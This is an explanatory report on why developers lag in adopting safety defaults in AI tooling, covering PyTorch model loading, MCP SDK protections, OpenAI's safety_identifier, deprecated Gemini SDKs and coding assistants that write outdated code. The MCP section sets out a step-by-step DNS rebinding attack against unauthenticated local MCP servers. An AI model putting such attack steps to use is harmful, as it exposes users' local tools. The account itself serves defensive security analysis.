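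That advice works for a company that loads only models it has trained itself, but it is less useful to an integrator whose product depends on both an old PyTorch version and downloaded models. Software distributors can sometimes help. *Debian LTS Advisory DLA-4389-1* (Leidert, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Debian, which maintains a version of the Linux operating system, had fixed the flaw in an even older release, PyTorch 1.7.1. But in 2026 Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* page still listed the newer PyTorch 1.13.1, in Debian 12, as vulnerable.

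Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6 left users exposed to another flaw in the restricted loader. According to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*), the flaw affects every version before 2.10 and lets a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch (2026) released version 2.10 on 21 January 2026, almost a year after 2.6. Debian 13 includes PyTorch 2.6, which Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page lists as vulnerable.

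The protection an application gets from `torch.load` therefore depends on both its version and its code:

| PyTorch version | Code doesn't set `weights_only` | Code sets `weights_only=True` | Code sets `weights_only=False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | Unrestricted | Restricted, with both flaws | Unrestricted |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Restricted, with the second flaw | Restricted, with the second flaw | Unrestricted |
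| 2.10 and later | Restricted, with both flaws fixed | Restricted, with both flaws fixed | Unrestricted |

Even a flawed restriction is better than none, because it blocks the simple attack in which a file calls `os.system`, so an attacker needs a file designed to exploit a particular weakness. But a developer who sets the option and stays on an old version may trust the restriction too much.

Frameworks other than PyTorch have this problem too. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports several previously unknown flaws in frameworks that advertise security settings or let people share complete models. In its survey, users tended to trust such settings despite these flaws. The paper concludes that a file format alone can't guarantee safe loading.

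### A confirmation before running a repository's code

Safetensors and `weights_only` don't protect an application that deliberately downloads and runs a model author's Python code. PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` function does this to load models from code repositories. All 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub, PyTorch's public catalogue, rely on custom code, according to Siddiq and colleagues.

In March 2026, PyTorch 2.11 changed the default for this function's `trust_repo` setting. Previously, if a developer left it unset, PyTorch displayed a warning but still downloaded and ran code from an unfamiliar repository. It now requires the user to confirm first, unless the repository is on a trusted list. PyTorch also removed the warning-only option, so code that explicitly set it needs editing. Here too, the new default was already an option in earlier versions.

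Developers can skip the confirmation prompt by setting `trust_repo=True`. Many automated systems run with nobody present to answer it, which gives their developers a practical reason to do so. Like `weights_only=False`, the setting would survive later upgrades. Confirmation also has limited value if the user can't judge the code, and approving a repository once doesn't guarantee that its later versions will be safe.

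The fairseq failure also involved `torch.hub.load`, which the application was using to fetch the latest fairseq code from the main branch. If fairseq's maintainers accepted the proposed opt-out, an application like this could receive it the next time it downloaded the code, without upgrading any package. It could also receive a malicious change this way.

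## Do protections added to agent SDKs and API parameters reach existing applications?

Some protections reach an application only when a developer upgrades a library or edits the code, and nobody appears to have counted how many developers do so. In December 2025, the SDKs for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, began to block one kind of attack by default, but only for servers built in certain ways. OpenAI's `safety_identifier`, which traces abuse to one end user, does nothing until an integrator adds it. Most of the available figures on MCP servers measure related behavior, such as how quickly maintainers fix other flaws, rather than the adoption of safety settings like these.

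### How a website can reach a tool on the user's computer

Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't need a separate connection for every tool a model uses. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching files or querying a database. An AI application connects to the server, and the model chooses which tools to call.

Many servers run on the user's computer. Some communicate with the application through stdio, a direct channel between two programs, which a website can't reach. Others use HTTP, the protocol of the web, and listen on localhost, an address that means "this computer". Their developers may not require a login, since only programs on the same computer should be able to connect.

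The user's web browser is one of those programs. A browser normally stops a page on one site from reading data on another, but it tells sites apart by name, and a site's owner decides which address the name leads to. An attack called DNS rebinding exploits this:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's site, and the browser looks up the site's address.
2. The attacker changes the address behind the name to localhost.
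3. The page sends another request to its own site. It now goes to the MCP server on the user's computer.
4. If the server requires no login, it carries out the request and the page can read the answer.

The attacker can then use any tool the server offers. An approval prompt in the AI application wouldn't help, because the page contacts the server directly. Most applications have no such prompt anyway. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 open-source applications required approval before running a tool.

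Servers can block the attack with a simple check. Every web request includes the name of the site it is meant for. In this attack, that name is still the attacker's, so a server that accepts only requests for "localhost" and its equivalents will reject the request.

### What the December 2025 fix covers

The Python and TypeScript SDKs both already had this check, but it was off by default. On 2 December 2025, the project published advisories for both SDKs and announced versions that turn the check on by default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) and *CVE-2025-66414* (2025). The new default applies only to servers that developers create with a particular function.

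| | Python SDK | TypeScript SDK |
|---|---|---|
| First version with the new default | 1.23.0 | 1.24.0 |
| Protected after an upgrade alone | Servers created with `FastMCP()` whose host setting is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost` | Servers created with `createMcpExpressApp()` that listen on localhost |
| Must also edit the code | Servers that use the lower-level `StreamableHTTPSessionManager` or `SseServerTransport` directly: add `TransportSecuritySettings` | Servers with their own Express setup: add `hostHeaderValidation()` |
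| Still unprotected | Older versions that never turned the option on, and lower-level servers that upgraded without the edit | Older versions that never turned the option on, and custom Express servers that upgraded without the edit |
| Not affected by the flaw | Servers that use stdio | Servers that use stdio |

The flaw matters only for servers that use HTTP on localhost without a login, a setup the project already advised against. GitHub still rated it 7.6 out of 10 in both SDKs and classified the Python flaw as an insecure default, as NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail* and OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) record. The Go SDK left the same protection off until version 1.4.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34742*.

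A tool that flags every Python server below 1.23.0 will therefore raise false alarms about those that use stdio, and it will pass an unprotected lower-level server that runs the newest version. The version numbers are also easy to confuse, because 1.23.0 is the fixed version in Python but a vulnerable one in TypeScript. The Python community's advisory database listed the flaw only on 7 July 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026), so a tool that relied on that database alone would have missed it until then.

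The project released the new default in minor versions, so projects with a floating range such as `^1.20.0` could get it at their next fresh install.

Even then, two groups may have to act before the fix takes effect. The maintainer of a local server has to release a version built on the new SDK, and the people who run the server, many of whom have probably never heard of the SDK, have to install it.

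### When the new default broke a working server

Upgrading to 1.23 stopped an MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, from working in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. According to Glama's copy of the project's document *MCP 1.23.x DNS Rebinding Protection Fix*, the code didn't pass a host to `FastMCP()`, so the SDK defaulted to `127.0.0.1` and turned the protection on. The server then rejected requests within Kubernetes because they were addressed to its internal network name, which wasn't on the list of allowed names.

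The developers had started the server with `--host 0.0.0.0`, which makes it listen on all of the computer's network addresses. But that option configured the separate program that receives web traffic and was not passed to `FastMCP()`. The same rule can also fail in the other direction, because if a developer passes `0.0.0.0` to `FastMCP()` itself, the SDK doesn't turn the protection on, even if the server is running on a laptop whose browser can reach it.

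The Nextcloud developers turned the protection off in all three of the server's modes. They argued that this was safe because their production deployments require a login, run on isolated networks and don't deal with browsers. These are good reasons for a server in a data centre, but the opt-out is in the code, so it also applies to anyone who runs the server at home, where those conditions may not hold. It will also remain in place after later SDK upgrades, as `weights_only=False` settings do in model-loading code.

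The document mentions the safer alternative of keeping the check and adding the server's real network names to the allowed list. That takes more work, because each organisation that runs the server has its own names, and an incomplete list would cause more failures. The developers could also have made the opt-out a setting for Kubernetes users only.

### How many servers still run an old SDK?

Nobody appears to have measured whether these protections reach existing applications, for either SDK. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects 24 published MCP flaws, five of them in SDKs, and uses the one in the TypeScript SDK as a case study. The paper traces that flaw partly to the original MCP specification, which left such protections undefined, but doesn't count the servers that adopted the fix.

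*MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could partly answer this question. It gathered 662,693 dependency declarations from MCP server projects, including which versions each project accepts. The paper doesn't report the share of old SDK versions, but a researcher could count the projects that pin an SDK version older than the fix. For projects that accept a range, the declarations wouldn't show which version is installed. The dataset is from June 2026, more than six months after the fix, so it would be a reasonable test.

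The closest measurement of how fast deployed servers change is about a protocol revision rather than a safety setting. On 28 July 2026, MCP dropped the opening exchange in which an application and a server agree on a version. Servers can support the old method, the new one or both, and there is no date for retiring the old one. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 1,000 randomly chosen entries from the official MCP registry on 24 October and 24 November.

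Among servers whose version was observable, 79.7% supported only the old method in October and 72.9% in November. Of the 422 old-method servers observable in both months, 27 (6.4%) had added the new method by November. Sixteen of those were under a single domain, where one operator may have changed them all at once. Seventeen of the 27 had required a login when queried about the new method in October, so they may have supported it already. Excluding all servers that required a login for that query leaves 10 of 386 (2.6%).

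Wang and colleagues stress that they measured how servers respond, not which SDK they run. When they asked for the protocol version of 25 November 2025, 185 of the 523 servers that answered in November (35%) offered an older one. The requested version came out a week before the SDK fix, so a server that doesn't support it may well be running an SDK from before the fix. This is only a hint, because some developers write their own protocol code or deliberately keep an old version. The servers tested were also remote, while the new default protects local ones.

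MCP's growth is also a reason to expect that many servers have the new default. InfoQ (2026) reported in August that MCP's SDKs had passed 400 million downloads a month, by Anthropic's count, four times as many as at the start of the year. Download counts include repeated automatic installs and don't distinguish between versions, but this growth suggests that many current servers were built after the fix. Their developers would have got the new default without migrating, much as new models on Hugging Face mostly avoid the pickle format while older ones keep it.

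#### Servers without an official SDK

An SDK fix can't help developers who write the protocol code themselves. In the study by Majeed and colleagues, 81.1% of applications used an official SDK and 18.9% had their own code. Those applications connect to servers, but the DNS rebinding default applies to the servers themselves, and the share of servers that use an official SDK could be quite different.

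There is some evidence that servers built on an SDK inherit its weaknesses. *MCPGuard* (2026) identified 19 places where the TypeScript SDK failed to enforce the MCP specification. It then sent two kinds of malformed data during the opening exchange with 32 public TypeScript servers, from companies including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted both kinds. Their developers had evidently not added their own checks, so the SDK's defaults probably determine how most of these servers behave.

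#### Exposure

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers and found signs of network access without a login in 9.57% of them. In a manual check, about 71% of such findings were correct, which would reduce the share to roughly 6.8%. A missing login is only one of the conditions for DNS rebinding, so these servers are not necessarily open to the attack.

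Scans of the public internet are even less relevant to this default, because an attacker can contact a public server directly, without the user's browser. The scans do show how hard it would be to track upgrades. Padilla (2026) found in *Exposed by Design* that 193 of 464 public servers had disappeared three days after an earlier scan. A researcher who counted only the vulnerable servers still online might mistake disappearances for upgrades.

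### How maintainers respond to reported flaws

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers, including four DNS rebinding flaws. Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53, an average of 37.3 days after the public report. The other 12 were still unfixed when data collection ended, and had been public for an average of 92.3 days.

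Most maintainers took the reports seriously. Shi and colleagues judged that maintainers gave high priority to fixing 33 flaws and low priority to fixing eight. In nine cases the maintainers replied but didn't fix the flaw, and in three they never responded. Four of the 41 fixes left the flaw exploitable.

These times probably understate how long maintainers would take to adopt a changed SDK default. Each maintainer in the study had a report of a specific flaw in their own server, whereas after the SDK advisories, maintainers had to work out for themselves whether their server was affected. On the other hand, the fixes in the study changed an average of 204 lines of code, while a `FastMCP()` server may need only a new version number. In both cases, the measured time ends when the maintainer changes the code, but users may run the old version for much longer.

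### What `safety_identifier` does

To use OpenAI's `safety_identifier`, an integrator has to edit the application to send the same scrambled ID with every request from the same person. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* suggests a session ID.

Developers may have to add the parameter more than once, because OpenAI says identifiers don't carry over between its APIs or between sessions. An application that generates text and images has to send the identifier with both kinds of request, and the Realtime API, which handles live conversations, takes it in a separate header. A developer could easily add it to the chat feature and forget the image generator.

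If OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back that user's responses while it runs extra checks. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. It may currently do this for risky biological or chemical activity. The integrator has to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

Without the parameter, OpenAI can't tell which user sent a dangerous request, and the integrator has less information for an investigation of its own.

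### One user suspended, or the whole organisation

OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber capable enough at hacking to need extra safeguards. Its *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to these models if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The suspension may cover a whole organisation if it doesn't send user identifiers. If the organisation sends a unique identifier for each user, the suspension may cover only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

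Suppose a security company serves 2,000 customers through one OpenAI account, and one customer uses the model to attack a hospital. Without identifiers for individual customers, the other 1,999 could lose the service too. OpenAI also acknowledges that its checks sometimes flag legitimate security research, so a company can lose access even if none of its customers are malicious.

The parameter reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI can still suspend an organisation that repeatedly breaks its rules. If an organisation has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store its requests, OpenAI may also suspend either one identifier or the whole account.

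Sending identifiers also has a drawback. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so an integrator whose customer is blocked by mistake can't get the block reversed. For most businesses, this is still much better than losing the whole service.

Developers had less incentive to send the earlier `user` parameter. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *User body parameter not read when connecting to the chat completions API*, one developer doubted that OpenAI had ever used it to warn anyone about a particular user, and noted that its description mentioned benefits only for OpenAI. This is one person's opinion, but anyone who shared it had little reason to send the parameter.

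### Who sends it?

No one appears to have published figures on how many applications send `safety_identifier`. OpenAI could calculate this from its own traffic. An outside researcher could search public code for the parameter, but would miss private applications, which probably have the most users.

The `user` parameter also helped OpenAI send similar requests to the same server, which could reuse earlier work. OpenAI split the parameter into `safety_identifier` and `prompt_cache_key`, according to a forum thread, *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*. A developer who cares mainly about speed and cost could adopt `prompt_cache_key` and ignore `safety_identifier`.

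Several libraries support the new parameter. Glitch9, which publishes an SDK for OpenAI's API, marks `User` as obsolete and tells developers to use `SafetyIdentifier` instead, so compiling code with the old name should produce a warning. *openai-tools 1.1.0*, the Docs.rs manual for a library in the Rust programming language, lists support for the parameter in two of OpenAI's text APIs. Support in these libraries doesn't show how many of their users set the parameter.

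A gateway, a service that passes an application's requests on to several AI providers, can also adapt those requests to each provider. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how Vercel's gateway takes one ID and sends it to OpenAI and Meta as `safety_identifier` and to Anthropic as `metadata.user_id`. If one provider fails and the gateway tries another, the ID goes with the request.

Vercel also converts the old `user` field into a safety identifier, so an application that has sent `user` for years can start sending the new parameter through the gateway without changing its code. But OpenAI's embeddings API, which turns text into numbers for comparison, has no `safety_identifier` field and still uses `user`, so an up-to-date application may need both names.

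### An upgrade compared with a code change

The main difference between the two protections is that OpenAI's identifiers have to come from the application, because only the application can match a request to one of its users. A gateway can rename an ID but can't create one, and no update to OpenAI's SDK could supply one either. Each integrator has to choose an ID, scramble it and pass it through every part of the application that calls a model. The MCP project, by contrast, could choose a safe setting for most `FastMCP()` servers, and an automated update tool can propose the new version to their maintainers.

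The MCP default can break a working server on the day of the upgrade, which makes developers notice the setting but also gives them a reason to turn it off. A missing `safety_identifier` breaks nothing until OpenAI takes action against the account, and the warning may come too late for the integrator to add it. An outdated MCP server endangers the person running it, who often didn't write it, while a missing identifier puts the integrator's own business at risk.

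An integrator can also add the parameter and get none of the benefit. OpenAI's sample code sends the fixed value `user_123456`. A developer who copied it unchanged would give every customer the same identifier, and if OpenAI blocked that identifier, all of them would lose access. The application would still appear in a search of public code as having adopted the protection.

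## Why do integrators stay on the old version?

Integrators put off upgrades because they do the work while much of the benefit goes to other people, or because they fear breaking a product that works. Sometimes the notice never reaches anyone who could act on it, or the old code sits in a library the integrators didn't choose. AI coding assistants are a newer cause because they often write code for library versions that were current when their training data was. No study ranks these causes. Most of the figures below come from ordinary upgrades, so they are only indirect evidence about the adoption of safety settings.

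### The integrator pays and others benefit

The work an upgrade takes depends on what the application does. When a provider retires a model, applications that only send prompts usually need a tiny edit. But Kim found a median of 63 changed lines in applications that let the model call tools, and 155 in those that look up documents for it. In 26% of migrations, developers had to change the hard-coded model name in three or more files. These counts exclude the time developers spend checking that the application still works, which may be most of the work.

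A stricter safety default often protects end users and outsiders more than the integrator. Let *c* be what the upgrade costs the integrator, *b* what the integrator gains from it, and *e* what everyone else gains. The upgrade is worthwhile overall, but the integrator has no financial reason to make it, when:

*b < c < b + e*

Suppose the developers of the tenants' chatbot would need two days, worth $1,500, to move to the SDK version that asks for confirmation before sending a letter. They expect the upgrade to save them $300 in handling complaints. If it would also spare tenants and landlords $4,000 of trouble from mistaken letters, the upgrade is worth making overall, but the developers would lose $1,200 by making it.

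A shutdown raises *b* to include everything the application earns, which fits the burst of repairs that followed Anthropic's shutdowns. Apart from this evidence, the explanation is plausible but largely untested. A good test would compare integrators who are themselves harmed by a weak default with those whose customers are harmed.

### Notices that miss the person who could act

Most developers in Kula and colleagues' survey hadn't known that their dependencies were vulnerable. Many integrators therefore probably never weigh the pros and cons of updating. A vendor can announce a deprecation in several places and still miss people, as Google did with its older Gemini SDKs.

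Google launched its first Python SDK for these models, google-generativeai, in 2023 and later replaced it with google-genai. In version 0.8.5 of the old library, Google asked "all users to begin planning their migration". Support for the older SDKs ended on 30 November 2025. Google (2025) labelled the old library's last release, on 16 December, "Deprecated" and "Inactive". Google also archived the code repository and added "deprecated" to its name, according to ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source packages.

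Developers read pages like these when they choose a library and have little reason to return to them. An existing project lists the package by name, and the installer can still find it.

Services that rate packages may not warn integrators that support has ended either. In late April 2026, DepScope's *google-generativeai* page still labelled the old SDK "safe to use" and gave it full marks for security. The label was correct in the narrow sense that the library had no known vulnerabilities, but Google had ended support five months earlier. DepScope is aimed at AI agents that write software, and an agent that relied on the label alone wouldn't learn that support had ended.

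### An old SDK inside someone else's library

Even a developer who reads the notice may be unable to act on it. LangChain.js, the JavaScript version of the LangChain framework, connected to Gemini through Google's old JavaScript SDK. In a forum thread, *Upgrade Google Generative AI SDK integration from @google/generative-ai to @google/genai*, a user pointed out that Google had deprecated this SDK and asked the maintainers to switch. The maintainers replied that they were "in the middle of a sprint to revisit our google integration".

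Other users then described problems caused by the old dependency. One kept getting an error when trying to use tool calling with Gemini 3 Pro. Another imported the names of Gemini's safety filter categories and thresholds from Google's new SDK, but LangChain.js required the old SDK's versions, so TypeScript rejected the mismatch. Developers could suppress the error, which this user considered a poor workaround. Since Google leaves these filters off by default for newer models, the outdated SDK made it harder for developers to turn them on.

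In the thread's last comment, a user noted that the Python version of LangChain had received some attention while LangChain.js still depended on the old package. The user gave the package's end of life as 31 August 2025, three months before support for the older SDKs ended.

The problem also affects people who don't write code. n8n is a tool for automating office tasks, and Flowise is a tool for assembling AI applications from ready-made parts. Both are distributed as container images, which include all the libraries they need. ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage : npm : @google/generative-ai* lists two versions of the old Google SDK in n8n 2.5.1 and three in Flowise 3.0.12, including the very early version 0.1.3. The Flowise image has 3,876 dependencies, so few of its users are likely to notice the old SDK.

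#### What the download figures show

People were still installing the old SDKs in large numbers in 2026, months after support ended.

| SDK | Language | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| google-generativeai (old) | Python | 4.2 million | One week, late April |
| google-genai (new) | Python | 47.8 million | One week, late April |
| @google/generative-ai (old) | JavaScript | 5.1 million | One month, reported in April |
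| @google/generative-ai (old) | JavaScript | 12.4 million | One month, reported in May |
| @google/genai (new) | JavaScript | 16.4 million | One week, June |

The Python figures come from DepScope's pages on the old SDK and *google-genai*. The old library made up about 8% of the two libraries' combined downloads. DepScope had earlier counted 3.8 million weekly downloads of the old library in mid-April, so its use wasn't obviously falling. The new library reached 69.1 million downloads by August.

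For JavaScript, the monthly figures for the old SDK work out to about 1.2 million and 2.8 million downloads a week. That is between 7% and 15% of the combined total, using DepScope's June figure for the new SDK. The range is wide because ecosyste.ms' *@google/generative-ai* page shows more than twice as many downloads in May as it had shown in April. Google hadn't released a new version for about a year, and a few automated systems are a likelier cause of the jump than a sudden rush of new applications.

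Download counts can overstate use. A project that runs its tests after every edit may reinstall the SDK hundreds of times a day, and PyPI Stats warns that its counts may include these automated builds and traffic from mirrors, which are copies of the registry. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, researchers can limit the count to downloads made with pip. That should exclude most mirrors but not automated builds, which also use pip.

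Download counts can also understate use of the old SDK. An application that installed the SDK in 2024 and has run ever since adds nothing to the 2026 figures. Someone who downloads the n8n image gets the SDK without contacting npm, so npm doesn't count it. Download counts don't show whether a program ever calls the library, either. A Flowise user who works only with OpenAI's models has Google's old SDK installed but never uses it.

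The figures therefore show that many systems still install the old SDKs, but not how many applications depend on them. They are even weaker evidence about safety, because Google runs Gemini's filters on its own servers and chooses the default for each model. An application on the old SDK can have the same filter as one on the new SDK.

### Fear of breaking what works

When integrators change models, a better average score doesn't guarantee better results on the tasks they care about. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) on 900 public test questions covering graduate-level knowledge, olympiad mathematics and following precise instructions. Each model answered each question 50 times, and only the model's name changed between requests.

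Repetition matters because a model can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many questions at once, and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points. A fall from 45 to 30 correct answers out of 50 would be large enough. They shuffled the answers between the two models 1,000 times to check how often chance alone would produce such a result. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the method flagged no questions.

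| Change of model | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
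| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six, performance got reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. An integrator whose product depends on one of those tasks would see the upgrade as a loss.

Some of the declines had more to do with format than ability. On the instruction test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when marking ignored small formatting differences. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

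Upgrading can also change the cost of running the application. On the same test, the average request to GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) than one to GPT-5.5. In mathematics, however, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 nearly halved token use.

Developers could look for such problems before they upgrade, but running each test once isn't reliable. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable declines across the nine comparisons. When they randomly picked one answer per question from each model, only 87 of these declines showed up as a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Another 88 such switches appeared where the full test didn't confirm a decline. A developer who runs each test once would therefore miss more than half of the real problems and spend time on many doubtful ones.

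The percentages are probably higher than most integrators would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, whereas many real tasks are easy enough for every version to get right. The study also covers only one company's models. It doesn't measure safety, and the models refused only ten of the 135,000 requests, so it can't show whether an upgrade makes a model more or less likely to help with something harmful.

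Integrators are often right to fear that a stricter safety default will break their software, because it blocks something the old default allowed. Earlier sections described two examples, the opt-outs in PyTorch code and the Nextcloud server's failure after an MCP upgrade.

### The case for staying

A developer may have good reason to stay on an old version. Suppose a pharmacy has spent three months testing a chatbot with its pharmacists. They have found the questions it gets wrong, and the developers have added a rule that sends those questions to a person. If the developers change the model, much of that work no longer applies. Some answers will probably improve, but others may become wrong in ways nobody has planned for, as Xu and Wu's results suggest. Until the pharmacists can repeat the tests, patients are probably safer with the old model.

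New releases can also be less protective than old ones, as with Gemini's filters. Some may contain malicious code that other people may find within a few weeks. Integrators who stay on an old release may still get fixes, since distributors such as Debian sometimes apply them to old releases.

Many of the flaws in old software don't affect the applications that include it. In their survey, Kaplan and Qian cite a study in which 73.3% of outdated clients (projects that use a library) were safe because they never used the vulnerable code. A library may contain hundreds of functions, and a flaw is often in just one of them. If the application doesn't call that function, the developers could spend the two days an upgrade would take on something that protects users more, such as their own confirmation screen.

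### When the case for staying fails

The 73.3% figure is a poor guide to safety defaults. An application may never call a vulnerable function, but a default takes effect whenever the application calls an ordinary function without specifying the setting, as with `weights_only` in PyTorch.

Even for ordinary flaws, an application that is safe today could become vulnerable if, as Kaplan and Qian note, its developer later starts using the flawed function. They also report that developers who realise they aren't affected take longer to update, so they may still have the flawed version when they start using that function. Developers can also be wrong about which code runs. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski found that functions a tool had marked as unreachable did run in practice.

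The argument is also weaker once the vendor stops fixing the old version. Age alone doesn't make software trustworthy. Kaplan and Qian cite npm research that found most vulnerabilities in packages more than 28 months old. If someone finds a serious flaw in google-generativeai in 2027, the developers who stayed on it will probably have to fix it themselves or migrate in a hurry.

Integrators who use a hosted model can only postpone the change. The pharmacy would still have to test a replacement before the shutdown, and if it waited until the last week, it would not have time for the careful testing that justified staying.

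Staying on the old version is hardest to defend when nobody decided to do it. The pharmacy knows which errors its old model makes and has a way to handle them, but a company whose build server has reinstalled the same SDK for two years may not know what the newer version would prevent.

The balance of risk also depends on who would suffer if the developers are wrong. An integrator may reasonably accept a risk to its own business, but it has less right to accept one on behalf of end users who don't know about it.

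### Coding assistants that write old code

Developers who ask an AI assistant for code can end up with an outdated version in a new application. This would count as technical lag but might not count as migration lag, because the developers never had an older version to migrate from.

Language models learn to write code largely from public repositories, which contain both old and new versions of the same call. A model completes a program by predicting what is likely to come next given the code so far. If that code resembles programs written before a deprecation, the old call may be the most likely continuation. The model has no separate list of deprecated functions to check, and it can't have learned about changes made after its training data ends.

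In a June 2026 talk, Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*, Mark McDonald of Google DeepMind said that six to twelve months can pass between when a company freezes a model's training data and when it releases the model. Sometimes a company also reuses the data for the next generation of models. Google's own models began to write good code for its first Gemini SDK only around Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, when Google was already replacing that SDK.

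In McDonald's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked for a program that uses Gemini, wrote one with the old SDK and the name of a Gemini 1.0 model that had already been shut down. The program failed the first time it ran, which makes the wrong model name easy to spot. But the old SDK may work normally, so the developer could correct the name and never notice that the SDK is outdated.

#### The first measurements

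Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, tested seven models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. They matched 145 deprecated functions in eight Python libraries with their replacements and searched public code for both. They found 9,022 pieces of code that used a deprecated function and 19,103 that used a replacement. They cut each of these 28,125 pieces off just before the function call and asked the models to write the next line.

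Most completions contained neither the deprecated function nor its replacement. Among those that contained one of the two, 25% to 38% used the deprecated function, depending on the model. When the original code had used the deprecated function, the models used it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 9% to 18% when the original code had used the replacement. An assistant that works on an outdated application is therefore likely to add more outdated code.

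Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the old function's name in the model's output and letting the model rewrite the rest of the line. This corrected more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the open-source models. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, point out that someone has to maintain the list of replacements and the user has to wait while a program checks the finished code. Retraining the model would avoid this but is too expensive to repeat for every change to a library. In three small models, they had some success editing only the parts that affect a particular function.

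These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date. The cause remains, because newer models' training data also stops at some date.

#### Tests in 2026

In *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, Schmid and McDonald (2026) gave Google's models 117 programming tasks involving the Gemini API. A model failed a task if it used an old SDK. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash each passed 6.8% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28%. According to McDonald's talk, the Gemini 2.5 models passed none.

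Google then provided a skill, a short file of instructions that an assistant opens when it is relevant. The file names the current models and SDKs, gives a brief example of each SDK and links to the documentation. The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 28.2% to 96.6% with the skill.

More documentation doesn't always help. An early version of the skill directed models to the full API specification, which had more than 80,000 tokens per file. When Google removed those links, most scores stayed the same or improved, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 70%.

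Newer models need less help. Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, passed more than 70% of the tasks without the skill and 90% with it. McDonald attributed the improvement partly to more recent training data and partly to extra training on Google's own SDK, which doesn't help the maintainers of other libraries.

A small independent test suggests that other companies' models have the problem to a lesser degree. In *Ever had Cursor confidently write a deprecated API?*, a post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer described giving Claude Opus 4.8 about 15 tasks for each of three libraries with recent major releases. The model scored between 80 and 90 out of 100, and its mistakes included using options that the new versions had removed. With so few tasks, one or two mistakes change the score considerably.

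Documentation helped less in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of older and smaller models. It tested 11 models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, on 270 changes to Python libraries. When the prompt included a short description of the change, the models followed it at least partly in about 75% of cases, but only 43% of those programs ran. With full documentation, 66% ran. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own work raised the share that ran by about another 11 points. Google's test was easier in one respect, because a program that avoided the old SDKs could pass even if it didn't run correctly.

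The assistant also has to receive the documentation. Google warns on its *google-genai* page that models "may suggest outdated or legacy code" and asks developers to copy a file of instructions into their tools. McDonald said the file worked well but almost nobody knew about it, and it added nearly 6,000 tokens to every request. Skills are shorter and easier to install, but they also go out of date, and developers aren't notified when this happens. Schmid and McDonald acknowledge that an old skill could eventually do "more harm than good".

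#### Old calls and safety settings

One of these studies, *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?* (Lin, Liu and Bao, 2026), tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 667 programming questions that people had originally answered with one of 20 obsolete libraries, including Pickle. Although the prompt called for code that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date", the models still struggled with some libraries that developers had abandoned for security reasons. They did worse when the question named the old library, and better when the prompt identified it as deprecated.

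The study accepted dill, joblib and json as replacements for pickle. Dill and joblib build on pickle and can also run code while loading a file, so a model could pass this test without making the program safer.

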